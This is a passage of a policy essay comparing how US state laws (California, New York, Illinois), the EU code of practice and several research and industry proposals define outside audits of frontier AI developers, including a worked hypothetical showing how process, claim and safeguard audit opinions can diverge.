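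The redactions resemble normal practice in financial auditing, where auditors do not publish their working papers. Investors who read a one-page opinion on ICFR see less of the evidence than METR's readers do. But PCAOB inspectors can review the auditor's files and have often found that the work did not support the opinion, whereas nobody has the job of reviewing METR's files.

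## What AI laws and audit proposals ask a verifier to judge

California and New York included yearly outside audits of AI developers in their safety legislation, then removed them. Illinois kept its audit requirement, which starts in 2028. In all three states, the audits were meant to check compliance with either the developer's own safety framework or the law requiring that framework. A developer could comply with both and still release a dangerous model.

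### The audits California and New York removed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the final text. Large developers must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Neither duty clearly requires a developer to hire outside evaluators.

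A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The Attorney General might therefore have to argue in court whether the developer followed its framework, without an auditor's report to start from. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

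An earlier version of the California bill would have required an independent auditor, from 2030, to report each year on whether the developer had "substantially complied with its safety and security protocol". The auditor would then have sent the Attorney General a summary that "fairly presents, in all material respects, the outcome of the audit". Accountants would recognise the second phrase because, under AS2, the auditor wrote that management's assessment was fairly stated. In the bill, however, the phrase covered only how faithfully auditors summarised their own reports, not whether the developer's claims were true.

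The bill's audit was also narrower than the advice behind it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits and called "independent risk assessment" essential. A California State Assembly analysis presents the bill's audits as a way of carrying out that advice, but describes their purpose as assessing whether developers comply with their own protocols. It says the 2030 start date gives the very young auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of the audits among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

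An audit requirement got further in New York, where the governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act required a yearly audit, which Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls an "independent compliance audit" and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as an audit of developers' "safety and security protocols". Developers would have published a redacted report and sent it to the state's homeland security division. The amendment removed the audit before the act's new starting date of January 1, 2027. The remaining requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends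 the RAISE Act*.

The two descriptions of the audit differ slightly. Someone who audits compliance checks what the developer did, while someone who audits a protocol might also ask whether the protocol is any good. The difference mattered under the original act, which also banned developers from releasing a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". If the audit covered compliance with every duty in the act, the auditor would have had to decide whether the released models were unreasonably risky, which would have been a direct opinion on the models, though nobody had called it one. The amendment removed the ban as well.

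### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI law on July 6, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. From January 1, 2028, they must publish a framework, comply with it and hire an auditor every year.

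The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* calls for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's "internal controls" in detail, including whether it has named senior people to implement the requirements and given them enough power to do so. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

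Much of this vocabulary comes from financial auditing, but without the definitions. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", the accountants' term for standards written for auditing company accounts. The PCAOB writes standards for audits of public companies, but the Act gives no public body that job for AI safety. The Act also leaves "internal controls" undefined, as DLA Piper points out. An auditor of ICFR who finds a single material weakness must conclude that the controls are ineffective, whereas an auditor in Illinois could describe a dozen faults in detail without concluding whether the controls work.

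Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations". The auditor will read about risks and safeguards to check that the developer assessed the risks as promised and applied the safeguards. But the Act does not require an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a law firm can describe the audit this way, ordinary readers will probably take a clean report to mean that the models are safe.

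The section on frameworks bans misleading statements much as California's law does, so an audit of compliance with that section should include what the developer has told the public about catastrophic risk. The ban has the same exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that was honestly and reasonably wrong has still complied, and the auditor can report that it complied without correcting the mistake.

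The drafters also seem to have been unsure what they were asking for. A separate section would let developers report serious incidents under a federal law instead of the Illinois one. One condition is that the federal law require audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and its incident reporting, on terms at least as strict as the Illinois Act's. But the Illinois audit does not explicitly cover either. It concerns compliance with the section on frameworks, and the rules on reporting incidents are in a different section.

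Auditors will get access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The Act does not specify whether "materials" includes the model itself. To protect its secrets, a developer can make auditors read documents on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking, though an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a conclusion later. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

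Only the developer is sure to see the whole report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by these officials from freedom of information requests, so the drafters must have expected officials to obtain some.

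### Testing the model under the EU code

Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. This is a very different job from the one outsiders have in Illinois.

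A developer can go without outside evaluators only if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The second exception is realistic because few people can do this work, but a developer could also claim it without searching very hard. The developer includes any outside evaluators' reports in its own report on the model, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies.

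The European code mostly leaves developers to check their own compliance, while outsiders test for the risk. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code's third draft recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their own frameworks. The final chapter kept a self-assessment, which covers both whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Illinois will instead have an outsider check compliance and the developer judge the risk. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, one auditor has to reach a conclusion on every duty.

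### Proposals from researchers and from Anthropic

Homewood and colleagues argue for reviews that check only compliance. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, which would examine whether a framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. Anthropic and the Emirati technology company G42 had already committed to compliance reviews. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework promised a review roughly every year that would "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

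A compliance review can make a company more likely to keep its promises, and it gives outsiders some assurance that the company did. It also costs money, might leak sensitive information and could embarrass the company. Homewood and colleagues set out options, from minimal to comprehensive, for who should do the review, what evidence to use and how much to publish. A company with a lax framework will pass easily. The distinction Homewood and colleagues draw at least makes this limitation clear, which the Illinois Act does not.

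*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), written by Brundage and colleagues for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a broader audit in which auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have deep access to non-public information and would look at the whole organisation instead of one model at a time.

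AVERI's scheme has four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. These levels would help readers tell a ten-day review from a year-long one, which is hard to do with the reviews published so far. But they measure how sure the auditor is, and an auditor can be very sure that a company followed a bad framework, so a model with an AAL-3 audit is not necessarily safer than one with an AAL-1 audit.

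DLA Piper reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from federal lawmakers, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar arrangement. Licensing would help determine who is fit to audit a developer, but a licensed auditor would still need to know what to give an opinion on.

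The most ambitious proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers what he calls an early outline of federal legislation, based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can take over its own development, and a generally slower pace at the frontier. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

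An official deciding whether to block a training run needs an opinion on how dangerous the run is. Knowing that the developer had followed its framework would not help much. Amodei's outline therefore depends on someone judging risk directly, whatever the auditors do. The embedded evaluators seem best placed to do this, since they would have employee-like access and would not have to wait for a yearly audit. Amodei notes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

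| Rule or proposal | What the outsider judges | Criteria | Access | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Nothing, unless the developer invites a check | None set by law | Whatever the developer allows | The public reads the developer's summary of outsiders' involvement |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Nothing, unless the developer invites a check | None set by law | Whatever the developer allows | As in California |
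| Illinois Act, from 2028 | Compliance with the section on frameworks; internal controls | The Act and the developer's framework | Materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | The model's systemic risks | The code's requirements for evaluations | Enough access to the model to test it | The AI Office |
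| Homewood and colleagues | Compliance with the developer's framework | The framework | Several options | The company, and others if it discloses the findings |
| AVERI | The developer's claims, systems and practices | The claims themselves and relevant standards | Deep access to non-public information | Investors and customers, among others |
| Amodei | Risk assessments, models and work inside the companies | Whatever Congress requires | Employee-like for embedded evaluators | The government, which could block training |

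### One clause, three opinions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models that reached "High" capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. In biology, "High" meant roughly that a model could help people with basic technical training create a known biological threat. An internal safety group reviewed the evidence and advised OpenAI's leaders.

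Suppose a hypothetical developer adopts the same clause and the same kind of safety group. It builds a model that reaches the threshold, adds a filter to block dangerous requests, and announces that its safeguards are sufficient. An auditor could write any of these sentences:

- **On the process:** "The developer reviewed its safeguards as its framework required before it released the model."
- **On the claim:** "The developer's statement that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk is fairly stated."
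- **On the safeguards:** "The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk."

The developer's procedure requires the filter to block at least 99% of 1,000 dangerous test requests. It blocks 995, the safety group reads the results and approves the release, and everyone keeps good records. But all the test requests were in plain English, and the filter misses 30% of requests that users disguise as fiction or computer code.

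If the public makes 2,000 dangerous requests in a year and a tenth of them are disguised, the filter will miss 60 of the disguised requests and about nine of the others. The developer's test implied that it would miss ten in total. An auditor could give an unqualified opinion on the process, because the developer did everything it had promised. The other two opinions should both be adverse, if the auditor thinks to try disguised requests.

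For its next model, the developer greatly improves the filter but, in a hurry, releases the model two days before the safety group meets and keeps no test results. An outsider later finds that the filter misses only one dangerous request in 1,000, disguised or not, which would be two a year. The opinion on the process should now be adverse and the other two unqualified. If the law punishes only a failure to follow procedure, the developer could be penalized for the second model but not the first.

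In both cases, the opinion on the developer's claim matches the opinion on its safeguards because the developer called the safeguards sufficient. If it had admitted that the filter was inadequate, the two opinions would have differed, as they would under AS2.

The right finding on "compliance" is less obvious for the first model. The clause requires the safeguards to achieve a result, which is to sufficiently minimise the risk, and they did not. On a literal reading, the developer broke its framework even though it followed every procedure. A reviewer following Anthropic's 2024 instructions to focus on procedure would have passed it. An Illinois auditor would have to choose between the two readings, because the Act requires the developer to "comply with" its framework but does not specify whose judgment of "sufficient" counts.

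How much a compliance audit covers therefore depends on how the developer writes its promises. An auditor can check the minutes if a clause requires safety staff to meet before each release, but has to judge the risk itself if the clause requires the risk to be low. Because breaking a promise can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise procedures rather than results. California and Illinois both require developers to publish and justify any material change to a framework within 30 days, so outsiders could see a developer replace promises about results with promises about procedure. But if the framework had promised only procedures from the start, there would be no change to publish.

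### Who prefers which, and why

If developers must accept an audit, they have good reasons to prefer one that checks compliance. They write the criteria, the auditor can work mainly from records, and a clean report does not commit anyone to the view that a model is safe. Auditors would probably prefer it too, since a statement that a committee met is easier to defend than a statement that a model was safe.

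*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a way for legislators to act while the evidence is still thin. If they set safety standards too early, they might entrench bad ones, but waiting could leave the public unprotected. The law therefore lets companies choose their own methods and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify what the companies claim.

This is a sensible case for flexible criteria but a weaker one for SB 53 as passed, because officials have little to verify with beyond incident reports, employees' complaints and summaries that developers write about themselves. They would learn more from an outside audit, even one limited to compliance. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree, since they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

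People who have to live with the models, or decide whether to invest in them, presumably care most about the risk itself, as do the researchers who propose that outsiders examine models and claims. But without agreed criteria, two competent evaluators could run the same tests on the filter and disagree about whether 69 failures a year is too many. They would probably agree about whether the safety group had met. A compliance audit is more reliable partly because the auditor doesn't have to make the harder judgment of whether the risk is acceptable.

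Others object to who is making the proposals. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) similarly describes Amodei as asking the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company, and reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. His prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the White House might still resist a bill.

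The charge is plausible because Anthropic has already taken some of these steps voluntarily, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had done nothing. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is odd for a company to want if it is only seeking an advantage.

The strength of the charge depends a good deal on the criteria. If Congress used one company's framework as the national standard, that company would gain and its rivals would have to catch up. The three state laws avoid this by letting each developer write its own framework, but each developer can then set itself an easy test. An independent body could write common criteria, as COSO did for internal control, though it would have trouble finding experts with no ties to the companies. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has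 joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI.
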